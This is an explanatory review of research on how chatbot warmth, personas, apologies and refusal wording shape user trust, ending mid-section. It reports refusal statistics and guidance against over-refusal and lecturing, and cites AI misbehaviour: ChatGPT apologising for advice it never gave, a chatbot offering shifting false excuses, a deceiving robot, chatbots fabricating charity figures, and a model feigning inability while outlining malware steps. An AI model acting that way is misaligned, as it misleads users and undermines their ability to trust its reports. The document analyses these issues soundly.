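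The main study in Lalot and Bertram's *When the bot walks the talk* (2024) had 1,001 participants, after two pilots with 313. Participants judged the personalised version of the chatbot Conversea to be more able, more benevolent and more human, and they were more inclined to use it. They did not rate its integrity significantly higher, and they did not trust it more overall.

Perceived integrity and ability best predicted trust, while perceived benevolence mattered less. This would explain why people found the personalised version friendlier but did not trust it more. They also thought it more capable, however, which might have been expected to raise trust. Their greater willingness to use it was associated with seeing it as human, and trust did not explain it. Increased use is therefore poor evidence that users have come to think a chatbot more honest.

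The weight on integrity fits Mayer and colleagues' proposal that integrity matters most at the start of a relationship, since participants had no history of their own with Conversea. However, the result is a correlation between answers to the same questionnaire, so people who already trusted the chatbot may have rated its integrity more generously. According to Kern, participants attributed these qualities to the AI itself, not just to the company behind it.

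Personalisation did even less in an experiment that asked people to make a decision. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) told 407 people in the UK about a fictional city facing flooding. Experts recommended setting money aside for the risks of a new barrier, which would leave less for other services. Participants decided whether to approve the budget and said how confident they were in the experts. They then questioned an AI assistant, which argued in every condition that the experts had exaggerated the risks, before deciding again.

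The assistant gave everyone the same arguments but varied its style. The warm style opened with praise such as "Great question" and added emojis. The tailored style said it would explain things through the participant's work, studies or hobbies, and used analogies from them. Some participants received both styles and some received neither.

Neither warmth nor tailoring significantly changed participants' trust in the assistant's competence or their emotional trust in it. Each on its own made the assistant slightly less persuasive. The researchers measured persuasion by how far participants' confidence in the experts fell on a scale from 0 to 100. It fell about 7 points less with warmth alone than with the plain assistant, and about 7 points less with tailoring alone. With both together, it fell 3.6 points less, a difference that could be due to chance.

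Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and tailoring may have signalled an intent to persuade, or that analogies about hobbies weakened the arguments about floods. Repeated mentions of someone's background may also seem odder in a neutral voice than in a friendly one. They tested none of these explanations. The tailored answers were also about 21 words longer, and once the researchers controlled for length and readability, the separate effects of warmth and tailoring were no longer significant.

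Participants' reliance on the assistant hardly varied between versions. Among those who had first approved the experts' budget, between 54% and 60% rejected it after talking to the assistant. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it later approved it. Because every participant heard the counterarguments from an AI, we can't tell how many would have changed their minds after reading the same arguments on paper. The experiment does show that many people can change their decisions after talking to an assistant even when it isn't charming. Participants who said they knew more about AI were more likely to follow the assistant, although they rated its competence lower.

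Personalisation raised perceived competence in the Basel study but not in the flood experiment. The two studies personalised their chatbots differently. The Basel chatbot recalled an earlier conversation, which is a useful ability, whereas the flood chatbot explained flood defences through someone's hobby, which shows very little ability. Trust stayed about the same in both studies.

Research on political persuasion is just as divided, as Yazan and colleagues recount. In three experiments, personalisation seemed to be the most effective strategy, but when a fourth added a group who received untailored messages, there was no significant difference. A study with 77,000 participants also found personalisation ineffective. In another study, GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than human debaters. Some of the apparent successes may have been due to the model's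 arguments rather than personalisation, since an experiment in which every message is personalised can't separate their effects.

### Personas and what people decide

Companies often give a chatbot a character, with a name, a mood and a way of reasoning. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) created eight versions of Alex, a chatbot raising money for an invented wildlife charity. The versions covered every combination of optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. The pessimistic versions dwelt on loss and death and never mentioned hope. The submissive ones were hesitant and apologetic.

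The 360 participants, from the EU and the UK, each talked to one version for three minutes. They then received an imaginary €10 and said how much of it they would give to the charity. Afterwards they rated Alex's competence, benevolence and riskiness, and how much they trusted it in general. The study had no separate scale for integrity.

Participants trusted the pessimistic versions 0.22 points less and rated them 0.37 points less competent. They rated the rational versions 0.36 points more competent than the emotional ones. They also rated the submissive versions 0.21 points more benevolent, a difference on the border of statistical significance. All these effects were small. Together, the three persona features explained under 2% of the variation in trust and about 6% of the variation in perceived competence.

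Donations did not differ significantly among the eight personas. If anything, people gave slightly more when Alex was pessimistic, even though they trusted those versions less, but this difference was also borderline (p = 0.05) and very small. Yet donations were €0.97 higher for each additional point of trust in Alex, and €0.92 higher for each additional point of perceived competence. Based on those figures, the pessimistic versions' lower ratings should have reduced donations by about €0.55 per person.

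If the small difference in donations is real, something else must have made up for that loss. The pessimistic versions put people in a considerably worse mood, and Genç and colleagues suggest that some may have donated to feel better. They did not test this, and since no one was spending their own money, the amounts are a weak guide to real generosity. The experiment is still a reason not to rely on trust ratings to predict behaviour, since a persona can lower people's opinion of a chatbot without making them less likely to do what it asks.

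The ratings also had little to do with how honest Alex was. The researchers had instructed all eight versions to make up realistic figures and stories for a charity that did not exist, but participants trusted the optimistic versions more than the pessimistic ones.

People do not always perceive the persona that a designer intended. In a separate check with 193 people, 89% correctly identified Alex as optimistic or pessimistic, but only 59% could tell whether it was authoritative or submissive. When it was both optimistic and submissive, fewer than a quarter recognised the submissiveness, perhaps because cheerfulness sounded like confidence. Authority had no effect on trust, which could mean that it doesn't matter or that participants didn't notice it.

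### How much of this concerns honesty?

Researchers describe most of these results as findings about trust, but they asked participants quite different questions:

| Study | Closest measure to integrity | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | One question about trust | Friendliness made some participants distrustful |
| Zhang and Zhao, in Dolan | Integrity, as part of trustworthiness | Trustworthiness was higher for warmth at low stakes |
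| Sun and Wang | Authenticity | Agreement raised it in a neutral tone and lowered it with compliments |
| Cheng and colleagues | Moral trust | Agreement raised it, and warmth alone did not |
| Lalot and Bertram | Integrity | Personalisation had no significant effect |
| Genç and colleagues | General trust | Pessimism lowered it slightly |
| Yazan and colleagues | Emotional trust and trust in competence | Warmth and tailoring had no significant effect |

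The best evidence on integrity comes from Cheng and colleagues and from Lalot and Bertram, who used large samples and measured integrity separately. Neither team found that a friendlier or more personal manner alone raised perceived integrity. Manner more reliably affects whether a chatbot seems benevolent or seems to have a human presence. In Sun and Wang's experiment, for example, compliments raised the sense of social presence from 3.56 to 4.10, a bigger change than either tone produced in authenticity.

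This need not mean that users can tell warmth from honesty, because the "neutral" chatbots were already quite pleasant. Yazan and colleagues' participants rated the neutral chatbot 4.49 out of 7 for warmth, above the middle of the scale, and Sun and Wang's participants found the neutral chatbot almost as complimentary as the one designed to flatter. The experiments therefore compare friendly chatbots with slightly friendlier ones. A curt or hostile chatbot, which few developers would sell, might well seem less principled, and the preference for an agreeable Robin hints at this.

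The findings conflict most sharply on the effect of agreeing with the user. Agreement raised moral trust in all of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, but in Sun and Wang's it made a complimentary chatbot seem less authentic. Sun and Wang's chatbot started with a balanced view and then visibly abandoned it, which may have counted against it because people judge integrity partly by consistency. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the AI took the participant's side from the start. The topics also differed, and people probably have more reason to welcome agreement about a quarrel with a friend than about self-driving cars. An experiment that varied both the topic and when the chatbot began to agree could test these explanations.

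Differences in stakes probably also explain some of the disagreement. Warmth did best in Zhang and Zhao's low-stakes dilemmas and slightly reduced persuasion in the flood experiment, where participants decided a public budget. But nobody in either experiment would suffer from a bad decision, and the participants' nationalities also differed between studies. Zhang and Zhao's were Chinese, Cheng and colleagues' were American and Yazan and colleagues' were British. No one ran the same procedure in several countries, so culture, stakes and wording could each account for part of the disagreement.

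All of these encounters were short. Participants talked to Alex for three minutes and to Sun and Wang's chatbot for six, and those in Basel only imagined talking to Conversea. Someone who uses a chatbot for months has time to tire of its compliments, catch its mistakes or grow attached to it. If perceived benevolence gains weight over time, as Mayer and colleagues expected, the goodwill that a warm manner creates could matter more to trust after months of use than after a few minutes, even if the system is no more accurate. Training a model to sound warm can even make it less accurate, according to a study by Ibrahim and colleagues that Yazan and colleagues cite.

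## What does an apology from an AI lead people to believe?

When people apologise, they usually mean that they know they did something wrong and will try not to do it again. A chatbot's apology suggests the same, but it is weak evidence of either. Chatbots often apologise just because a user has complained, and the apology does not change the underlying model. In experiments, apologising still tends to restore some trust in a system that has failed, though often not all of it.

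### What an apology commits a person to

The philosopher Nick Smith describes an ideal he calls the categorical apology, the most serious kind one person can give another. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) lists its twelve features, which include admitting the facts, accepting blame for a wrong that was one's own, committing to reform and feeling regret. Most real apologies lack some of these features. A bank's recorded apology for keeping callers on hold lacks nearly all of them, and callers would lose little without it.

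Suppose the chatbot had told the woman with the blood pressure tablets to take them at the wrong time of day, and she corrected it after reading the leaflet. It might reply that it is so sorry, that it made a mistake about the timing, and that it will be more careful in future.

| What a full apology requires | Could the chatbot's apology meet it? |
|---|---|
| Admitting the facts | Yes, if it describes the error correctly, which she can check |
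| Accepting blame | In words only, since responsibility lies with the people who build and run the system |
| Committing to reform | For the rest of the conversation at best |
| Feeling regret | Probably not, and the words would be the same either way |

Even the facts an AI admits to in an apology are unreliable. In AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, the writer told ChatGPT that a startup had followed its advice and hired a giraffe as chief executive. ChatGPT had given no such advice, but it said it was genuinely sorry and began to explain the thinking behind its recommendation. Magnus and colleagues describe a more ordinary case, in which a chatbot declined to link to its sources, saying that links might violate copyright. When the user objected, it withdrew that reason, gave another and apologised for the confusion. The user could not tell whether the second reason was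 any truer than the first.

Magnus and colleagues conclude that a chatbot can offer only a rote apology, like a recorded one from a bank. In their view, apologising is an act, like passing a verdict, and requires someone who can take a stand on their own conduct. They acknowledge that some philosophers think language models have states resembling beliefs, but argue that to apologise, a model would also need beliefs about itself as the one who did wrong.

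Users might treat a chatbot's apology as useful make-believe, as Mallory suggests they do with its factual statements. Someone who tells a friend to look for Orion's belt is using a fictional hunter to point out real stars. Pretending that a chatbot is asserting something can be useful in the same way, because it directs the user to a claim about the world. But pretending that the chatbot is sorry only adds to the fiction about it, unless its apologies vary with something real, such as how serious the mistake was.

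### Failures of skill and failures of honesty

Between people, the effect of an apology depends on what sort of failure it admits. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) starts from the idea that an apology both confirms guilt and signals an intention to do better. People readily believe that a competent person can have a bad day, so admitting a failure of competence does little harm and the promise to improve helps a lot. But they also believe that an honest person would not cheat in any situation, so one admitted act of dishonesty does lasting damage that later good conduct barely repairs.

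Kim and colleagues tested this with 200 business students, who played managers hiring a senior tax accountant. The students watched a filmed interview in which the recruiter said that the applicant, according to references from her last employer, had filed a return understating a client's income. In one version she had not known the tax rules, and in another she had done it deliberately. She then either apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

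Apologising generally worked better than denial when the candidate was accused of ignorance. When she was accused of dishonesty, participants rated her integrity higher if she denied it, and were more willing to hire her and give her responsibility. Matching the response to the fault showed no advantage in ratings of her competence or in a general measure of willingness to take a risk on her. *Denial outperforms apology* (Fuoli et al.) reports that later experiments on trust between people have repeatedly found the same pattern.

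An invented citation could count as a failure of competence or of integrity. The model produces a reference by continuing a pattern, much as it produces any other sentence, and may have checked nothing. *New sources of inaccuracy* attributes such errors to systems with no intent to deceive, which makes them failures of competence. But a person who supplied an author, a journal and page numbers for an article that did not exist would almost certainly be lying. A user who judges the chatbot by that standard will see a failure of integrity, and might take an apology as confirmation that it lied.

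Denial would be no better once the user has looked for the article and found nothing, because the user would recognise it as a second falsehood. When participants in Kim and colleagues' second experiment learned that the applicant was guilty, trust recovered better if the applicant had apologised rather than denied it.

Rogers, Webber and Howard (2023) studied apologies from a robot that had deceived people. According to *What happens when robots lie?*, none of the apologies fully restored trust, but a bare "I'm sorry" that did not admit to lying repaired it better than the other responses. The researchers found this worrying because people tend to assume that false information from a robot is a system error, and a bare apology exploits that assumption. Kim and colleagues' theory offers an explanation. Unless the robot admits to lying, people can mistake the lie for a failure of competence,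 which they forgive more easily than dishonesty.

### Which apologies people prefer

Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, asked 162 people to choose between apologies for three kinds of chatbot error. The participants read conversations in which a user called Alice noticed a mistake. In one, the chatbot gave the wrong time for a booking. In another, Alice said she liked problem-solving and teamwork, and the chatbot suggested nursing or teaching, so she asked whether it would have told a boy the same. In the third, the chatbot cited an article on mindfulness that did not exist.

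Participants then saw two apologies at a time and picked one. The rote apology was just "I'm sorry". The explanatory one added a cause, such as a missed time zone, biased training data, or writing from patterns without checking. The empathic one began "I'm so sorry" and described the harm, such as wasted research time. The same correction followed every apology, and Alice was always satisfied with it.

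The percentages that the researchers report for participants' reasons imply that explanatory apologies won about 40% of all choices, empathic ones 32% and rote ones 28%. If people had no preference, each would have won a third. The order depended on the mistake:

| Mistake | Order of preference | Statistically significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong booking time | Explanatory, empathic, rote | All three |
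| Biased career advice | Empathic, explanatory, rote | Empathic over each of the others |
| Invented citation | Explanatory, empathic, rote | None |

About half of the people who chose an explanatory apology said they appreciated the explanation, while fewer than 5% said it made the chatbot more trustworthy. In 12% of the cases where people rejected an explanatory apology, they said it made excuses or shifted the blame. This was a particular problem in the bias conversation, where some thought the chatbot was using its training data to justify sexism. Most people who chose the rote apology liked that it was short.

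Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that people had no clear preference after the invented citation because human conversation offers no real parallel. People who make up easily disproved facts tend to deny it when caught, whereas chatbots apologise freely. Participants may also have disagreed about whether the invention was a blunder or a lie, and so wanted different things from an apology.

The experiment measured which apology people preferred, not whether any apology increased trust or reliance. Participants said whether they would trust the chatbot's next answer, but that question was about the mistakes, not the apologies. They were more willing to trust it after the wrong booking time than after the biased advice or the invented citation. People who choose an empathic apology also don't necessarily believe that the chatbot is sorry. Participants who thought chatbots were less capable of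 thinking, planning and understanding feelings were more likely to choose one.

### Who takes the blame

People generally think better of someone who accepts blame than of someone who passes it on, but this may not hold for machines. Kim and Song (2021), in *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust*, had 193 people make 40 choices in a stock market game with advice from an AI agent. The agent lost their trust and then apologised, blaming either itself or something outside it. Trust recovered better after self-blame if the agent was human-like, but better after it blamed outside causes if it was machine-like.

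The same words can therefore have opposite effects depending on how the system presents itself. A developer could choose the explanation that suits the chatbot's persona, even if it is false. For example, if a fault in the model caused the bad advice, a machine-like agent would regain more trust by giving the false explanation.

*I believe AI can learn from the error or can it not* (2023) reports a similar game with 150 participants, which also varied whether they thought of AI as able to improve or as fixed. Trust fell less among those who thought AI could improve, and it also fell less when the apology blamed outside causes. But trust recovered most among people who thought of AI as fixed and heard it blame outside causes. They may have reasoned that an AI that can't improve would keep any fault of its own, while a problem with an outside cause would pass.

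### When the errors continue

A single apology doesn't show whether the system will fail again, so some researchers have made systems fail repeatedly. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, had 54 people solve six puzzles with a robot arm that they had programmed to fail in three of them. The robot froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or missed a piece and carried on as if it were holding it. Each participant saw the robot react in three ways. After one failure, it did nothing to acknowledge the problem. After another, it apologised in case something had gone wrong and left any repair to the participant. After the remaining one, it named the fault, apologised and, if it had misplaced or missed a piece, fixed the problem.

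Average trust fell from 6.66 out of 7 before any failure to 5.69 after the first. When the robot had misplaced or missed a piece, participants trusted it more if it apologised than if it ignored the failure. The vague apology did not do significantly worse than the exact one with a repair, but a study this small could easily miss a moderate difference. Apologising made no significant difference after the robot froze, when participants could see that the freeze had ended.

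These ratings covered only trust in the robot's performance, not its integrity. Both apologies also acknowledged the failure, and the acknowledgement may have been what helped. Trust did not fall significantly further after the second and third failures.

Trust in a robot's integrity may be harder to recover. Esterwood and Robert tested apologies, denials, promises and explanations from a robot that kept making mistakes. According to the summary of their results in *When Robots Say No* (2025), none of the four fully repaired trust in the robot's integrity or brought trust back to its original level. This may be because the robot made its next mistake before trust could recover.

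Promising to improve can restore trust, but it is risky. Tabatabaei and colleagues describe one study in which a promise restored more trust than an explanation did. In another study, by Nesset and colleagues, a robot promised to improve and then failed again, and trust fell further than when the robot had said nothing about the first failure. People had evidently taken the promise seriously. A chatbot that promises to be more careful runs the same risk, and it usually has no means of keeping the promise.

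*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) examined students' conversations with ChatGPT outside the laboratory. It found that an apology from ChatGPT was the strongest positive predictor that a student would keep using it, while wrong answers and statements about its limits predicted the opposite. The paper suggests that apologies restore trust, but continued use doesn't show that students trust ChatGPT. The apology also may not be why they continue, because ChatGPT often apologises after a student has pointed out a mistake, and students who bother to do that probably intend to continue anyway.

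### Does "sorry" mean it will do better?

Some people expect a chatbot to learn from its mistakes. When Ashktorab and colleagues asked for reactions to a chatbot's errors, about 10% of comments on a wrong booking time and 14% of comments on an invented citation mentioned that AI can learn or improve. One participant thought the booking error should be enough to teach the AI not to repeat it.

Within a conversation, this is partly true. The model receives the earlier messages along with each new one, so once the woman has corrected the time for her tablets, the model has the right time when it writes its next answer. It will probably use that time, although it can still repeat the mistake. Her correction would have the same effect if the chatbot had never apologised.

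If her brother asks the same question in a new conversation, the model has no record of hers and may repeat the error. Some chatbots save notes from one conversation and use them in the next, but Magnus and colleagues point out that users may not know whether their chatbot has this feature or whether it is on. A saved note would also help only her, not her brother. The model itself changes only if the developer trains it further or replaces it. The developer might use conversations like hers to do this, but the chatbot's apology would not commit anyone to it. Magnus and colleagues say that a better answer later is no evidence that the apology expressed a decision to change.

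So she has good reason to expect the right answer if she asks again in her next message, but much less if she asks next week. She would learn more from asking again in a new conversation, with memory switched off, than from any promise.

An AI can deserve some credit for correcting its own error. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) compared ways of correcting a false statement made by a social chatbot called Drew. Participants came to believe the correct version about equally well whether it came from Drew, a web page or an expert chatbot. Drew stayed as credible as before only when it corrected itself, though some participants' trust did not fully return. This response was reasonable, since Drew had supplied the right answer, but it would be a mistake to conclude that Drew's other statements were any more accurate.

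### How an apology can still be useful

A defender of chatbot apologies can accept all this and still argue that an apology without remorse can be useful, because it can mark an error. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three functions of an apology: comforting the person harmed, restoring the offender's standing, and passing on information. The person harmed can use that information to work out what went wrong and how far to trust the offender in future, and a chatbot could provide it without feeling anything.

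In the explanatory apology for the invented citation, the chatbot told Alice that it writes from patterns in its training data without checking, which is a reason to look up every other reference it has given her. A good apology like this should lower her trust in the chatbot's references but not in, say, its grammar. Most of the experiments define success as restored trust, so such an apology would count as a failure.

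The reply works only if chatbots are more likely to apologise when they have made an error. If a chatbot apologised after every complaint, users couldn't tell from an apology whether it had made a mistake. Magnus and colleagues suggest that a better system would not apologise when it was right, would apologise more strongly for more serious mistakes, and would warn people not to use it for tasks it cannot do reliably. Users can test the first of these by objecting to an answer they know is correct.

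The message may not need the word "sorry". Google's *Apologies*, a guide for designers, recommends offering solutions instead of most apologies, partly because frequent apologies may undermine confidence in the persona. Developers have also dropped apologies from many refusals. After an error, the chatbot could tell the woman that its earlier answer was wrong and give her the right time. Ashktorab and colleagues did not offer participants a version without an apology, but they propose including one in future experiments.

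## How do AI systems refuse, and what does the wording convey?

When recent AI models refuse a harmful request, they usually refuse outright and give a moral reason, and the newest ones rarely apologise. People tend to refuse each other more gently. The reason a chatbot gives can place responsibility for the refusal on its own limits, its maker's rules, or the person who asked.

### Why saying no is awkward

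Brown and Levinson's politeness theory also explains why people word refusals so carefully. According to their 1987 book, a threat to someone's face (the wish for approval or for freedom to act) is more serious when the two people are not close, when the hearer has power over the speaker, or when the act is a large imposition by the standards of their culture. The more serious the threat, the more speakers soften it. Other scholars doubt that the theory fits all cultures equally well.

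A refusal goes against both wishes. Suppose a woman asks a friend to lend her his car for the weekend. If he says no, he turns down something she hoped he would gladly do, and she has to change her plans. He can soften the refusal by apologising, hedging or explaining, though this somewhat damages his own face. Criticising her for asking would make the refusal worse. Even a helpful suggestion, such as taking the train, pushes her slightly towards something she did not ask for.

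Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* that explanations also assign blame. If the friend says his car won't start, he is the one who can't deliver. If he says his insurance covers no other drivers, the responsibility lies with the insurer. If he says she drives recklessly, it lies with her, and this is the only one of the three refusals in which he judges her.

### A scheme for coding refusals

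Li and colleagues used these ideas to build a three-layer coding scheme for AI refusals. Layer 0 records whether the response fulfills the user's request fully, partly or not at all. Coders go by what the response does, because some responses state a refusal but then help, and others agree to help but then don't.

The test counts a response as compliance only if it does what the user requested. In one example, a user asked for code for a Trojan horse, a malicious program disguised as a legitimate one. The model replied that it wasn't capable of writing code, then outlined the steps a malicious developer might take. The researchers coded this as non-compliance, so a response they count as a refusal can still be harmful.

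Layer 1 applies only to refusals and records the main reason:

- A bare refusal gives no reason.
- A capacity-based refusal cites something the model lacks, such as information, tools or feelings.
- A policy-based refusal cites the model's guidelines, training or programming.
- An ethics-based refusal cites harm, illegality or some other wrong in the request.

Coders do not count the phrase "as an AI" as a reason by itself. If a response gives several reasons, they choose the one closest to the words of refusal. Policy and ethics overlap, since companies write many of their rules for ethical reasons. Li and colleagues separate them because a model that cites its guidelines attributes the limit to someone else, while one that calls the act wrong presents the judgement as its own.

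The second layer of the coding scheme describes the form of a refusal. A refusal is explicit if it directly negates the requested act, as in "I can't write that", and implicit if the user has to infer it from something like "I don't feel comfortable". Coders then note any of eleven accompanying features. Five protect the user's face: an apology, a hedge, an explanation that comes before the refusal, agreement with something the user said, and sympathy. Three express a moral judgement: calling the request wrong, recommending a better course of action, and stating a general principle, such as that everyone deserves respect. The other three are offering different help, giving that help, and mentioning that the speaker is an AI.

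### How 16 models refused

The researchers sent 200 harmful prompts, covering 14 kinds of harm, to 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and Qwen. Of these prompts, 132 came from a safety test called SORRY-Bench and 68 from a collection of real conversations. Two of the researchers coded 100 responses by hand and agreed completely on which were refusals and what reasons they gave. Another model, GPT-5.5, then coded all 3,200 responses. It matched the human codes 95% of the time on whether a response was a refusal and 94% of the time on the reasons, but was less reliable on some finer features.

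The models refused 77% of requests and complied at least partly with 21%. A provider's safety filter blocked most of the rest. The models refused 95% of requests about violent crimes but only 47% of those for specialised advice, the category closest to questions about medicine.

The models gave an ethical reason in 70% of their refusals, gave no reason in 23%, cited policy in 6% and cited inability in 1%. Nine in ten refusals were explicit. No model hedged, and only 3% of refusals opened with an explanation. The models softened their refusals mainly with other kinds of help, which they offered in 55% of refusals and provided in 39%.

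OpenAI's and Anthropic's early 2024 models apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but their early 2026 models did so in 0 to 4%. Not every developer's models show this decline. Meta's two Llama 3.1 models, among the oldest in the study, never apologised, while Qwen3-32B still did so in 61% of its refusals.

OpenAI's newer models were also more likely to offer other help when they refused. GPT-4o did so in 4% of its refusals, GPT-5 in 52% and GPT-5.3 in 85%. The share of refusals that actually provided such help rose from 7% to 66% and then fell to 39%, so GPT-5.3 offered alternatives more often than it provided them.

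### Do models that moralise more comply less?

Someone who hears a chatbot object on moral grounds might suppose that it is less willing than others to help with something harmful. Li and colleagues did not test this, but their results for individual models allow a rough check. Here are seven of the 16:

| Model | Refusals giving an ethical reason | Refusals calling the request wrong | Harmful prompts it fully or partly complied with |
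|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92% | 82% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.3 | 87% | 61% | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87% | 84% | 31.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% | 91% | 34.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 11% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18% | 10% | 22.5% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 4% | 21.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro condemned requests in a larger share of its refusals than any other model, yet it complied with about a third of the prompts. Llama 3.1 8B complied least often, and it mostly refused with a stock sentence that gave no reason. Across all 16 models, the correlation between how often a model refused and how often its refusals gave an ethical reason was −0.14, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Leaving out the three models that mostly gave bare refusals raises the correlation to 0.39. Users might expect a positive correlation, but with only 13 models, one this size could easily be chance.

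The comparison can't rule out a real link. Four models appear twice, once with step-by-step reasoning and once without, so there are only 12 distinct models. Those from the same company probably share much of their training. The reasons also come only from the requests each model refused. A model that complies with milder requests will refuse mainly the worst ones, which may call for more moral language. Filters also stopped 9.5% of the prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 before the models could answer.

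So a moral tone is at best a weak guide to how often a model will help with harm.

### One request, five answers

Refusals of the same request can give very different impressions depending on the reason given. The woman with the blood pressure tablets asked whether she could halve the dose, which is borderline because the answer might help her or lead her to undertreat herself. The five replies below are invented and coded with Li and colleagues' scheme. Li and colleagues analysed only the models' words and did not test users' reactions, so the last column contains predictions.

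| Reply | Code | What she might infer |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that." | Refusal, bare, explicit | The subject is forbidden, or she shouldn't have asked, or something went wrong |
| "I can't tell you whether that's safe, because I don't have your readings or medical history." | Refusal, capacity-based, explicit | It would answer if she supplied the information |
| "My guidelines don't let me advise on changing a dose." | Refusal, policy-based, implicit | The company is protecting her, or itself |
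| "I won't help you cut a prescribed dose. That would be irresponsible, and you should see your doctor instead." | Refusal, ethics-based, explicit, calls the request wrong, recommends a better course | It has principles, and it disapproves of her |
| "Some tablets can't be split, and a lower dose may let your blood pressure rise again. I can't say whether half is enough for you, but a pharmacist can." | Partial compliance, so no further codes | It took her question seriously, and the limit concerns her own case |

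The chatbot originally replied that it could not advise her to change a prescription. This would probably count as a bare refusal, because the chatbot gave no reason.

She could test the chatbot's claim that it can't answer by giving her readings and asking again. If it still refused without saying what else it needed, she would have some reason to doubt its explanation. The policy reply gives her less to test, and she might just rephrase the question or try another chatbot. The ethical reply is most likely to affect how she rates the chatbot's integrity, but it could raise or lower her rating. By Mayer and colleagues' definition, she will credit the chatbot with integrity only if she accepts its principle, and being called irresponsible may not persuade her to accept it.

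She can't tell from any of the replies what actually caused the refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adjusting a model's internal activity in different directions changed the kind of reason it gave for refusing.

### What developers say they want

OpenAI states its refusal policy in its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells models to decline illicit requests without being "judgmental, condescending, or shaming the user for asking". Models may explain the likely consequences or suggest alternatives. For a clearly malicious request, such as how to grow more of a dangerous pathogen, a flat refusal is enough.

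In one pair of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb. The model should calculate it if the user asks for nothing else, but refuse if the user says they want to build the bomb and need to buy enough explosives. The formula is school geometry, but OpenAI explains that helping would implicitly endorse the plan. The refusal is therefore more a moral stand than a way to withhold information, yet the recommended wording only apologises and says that the model can't help with quantities for explosives.

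The woman's first question, about dizziness, closely resembles another of OpenAI's examples. OpenAI recommends explaining common causes and when to see a doctor, without diagnosing the user. In a similar example about buying shares, it treats an answer that only disclaims professional expertise as a failure. This fits safe completion, an approach that Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2025. Li and colleagues summarise it as meeting the need behind a request while leaving out harmful details.

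OpenAI also wants refusals to be honest. If a developer has restricted a chatbot to metric units and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles, the chatbot should say that it can't use miles and give the distance in kilometres. Refusing outright and switching units without saying so both count as violations. But OpenAI lets the business running a chatbot keep some instructions secret. In another example, a shop tells its assistant that it can't give refunds and should sound empathetic when saying so. The assistant may reveal the first instruction but not the second. A customer could then take the sympathy for goodwill, with no way of knowing that the shop had ordered it.

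Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models has a similar aim. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) say Claude should avoid lecturing people who haven't asked for ethical guidance, assuming bad intent without good reason, and refusing because of unlikely harms. They worry that narrow training can shape a model's broader character. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help on emotional topics, even when that doesn't serve the person, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person.

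They also ask Claude to be a "transparent conscientious objector". Claude doesn't have to give its reasons for declining, but it must not pretend to be doing its best while holding back. By default, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, regardless of a business's instructions, so they can look elsewhere. *Open Problems with Claude's Constitution* endorses being open about holding back as a good rule for people too.

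The refusals that Li and colleagues collected match these aims only in part. Claude Opus 4.6 called the request wrong in 82% of its refusals, but this is a poor measure of moralising because it counts any statement that a request is illegal or harmful, and all the requests came from sets of harmful prompts. The model stated a general moral principle, which is the feature closest to a lecture, in only 1% of its refusals, compared with 25% for Qwen3-32B when it used step-by-step reasoning. The decline in apologies from OpenAI's models is harder to explain from the company's published guidance, since several of the refusals it recommends begin with "Sorry". Li and colleagues leave open whether developers intended the decline or caused it by training for something else.

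### Should a refusal mention right and wrong?

Li and colleagues argue that models' refusals do too little to protect the user's face and risk sounding morally superior. Their strongest example is suicide and self-harm, where refusals were more sympathetic than on other topics but about 40% still called the request or the intention wrong. People who think about harming themselves often already feel ashamed, and clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude. A model can withhold dangerous information from them without blaming them.

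A sympathetic refusal can also offend the user. When a user asked where to stab someone to paralyse them, Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused and urged anyone having thoughts of harming others to see a mental health professional. Li and colleagues think such replies imply that the user is ill and may provoke an argument. That is plausible, but they have no data on how users responded. Sparing the feelings of someone who wants to paralyse another person also seems much less important than in the self-harm case.

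Tactful wording can conflict with clarity and honesty. A hedged refusal may encourage the user to keep trying, and a bare one leaves them guessing at the reason. If the real objection is that someone could get hurt, blaming a rule hides it, and claiming to be incapable may be false. People often refuse politely by telling small lies, such as saying their car won't start when they don't want to lend it. Askell and colleagues rule out even white lies for Claude, so a model that follows their guidance has fewer ways to be tactful than a person does.

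A model can often satisfy both sides by describing the harm without accusing the user. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model declines to give bomb-making instructions because they "could cause real-world harm", then offers to explain general engineering steps from safe fields. This reason is still moral, but it is about what the instructions could do, so a curious student could accept it without feeling accused. Similarly, a model could tell the woman with the tablets that too low a dose could leave her blood pressure dangerously high.

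Explaining a refusal is harder when the model refuses because of what it suspects about the user. It would answer the same question from someone else, so giving the honest reason would amount to accusing the user. Anthropic's guidance lets Claude withhold the reason, which spares an innocent user the insult but leaves them no chance to correct the mistake.

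## How do people judge an AI that refuses?

People usually dislike it when a chatbot refuses them, especially when it gives no reason, but they may still think it has principles. Most researchers have measured satisfaction with refusals, which is closer to liking a chatbot than to judging its integrity. The few results that bear on integrity suggest that people are divided about refusals in general but approve of them when the request is plainly dangerous.

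### What a refusal costs in votes

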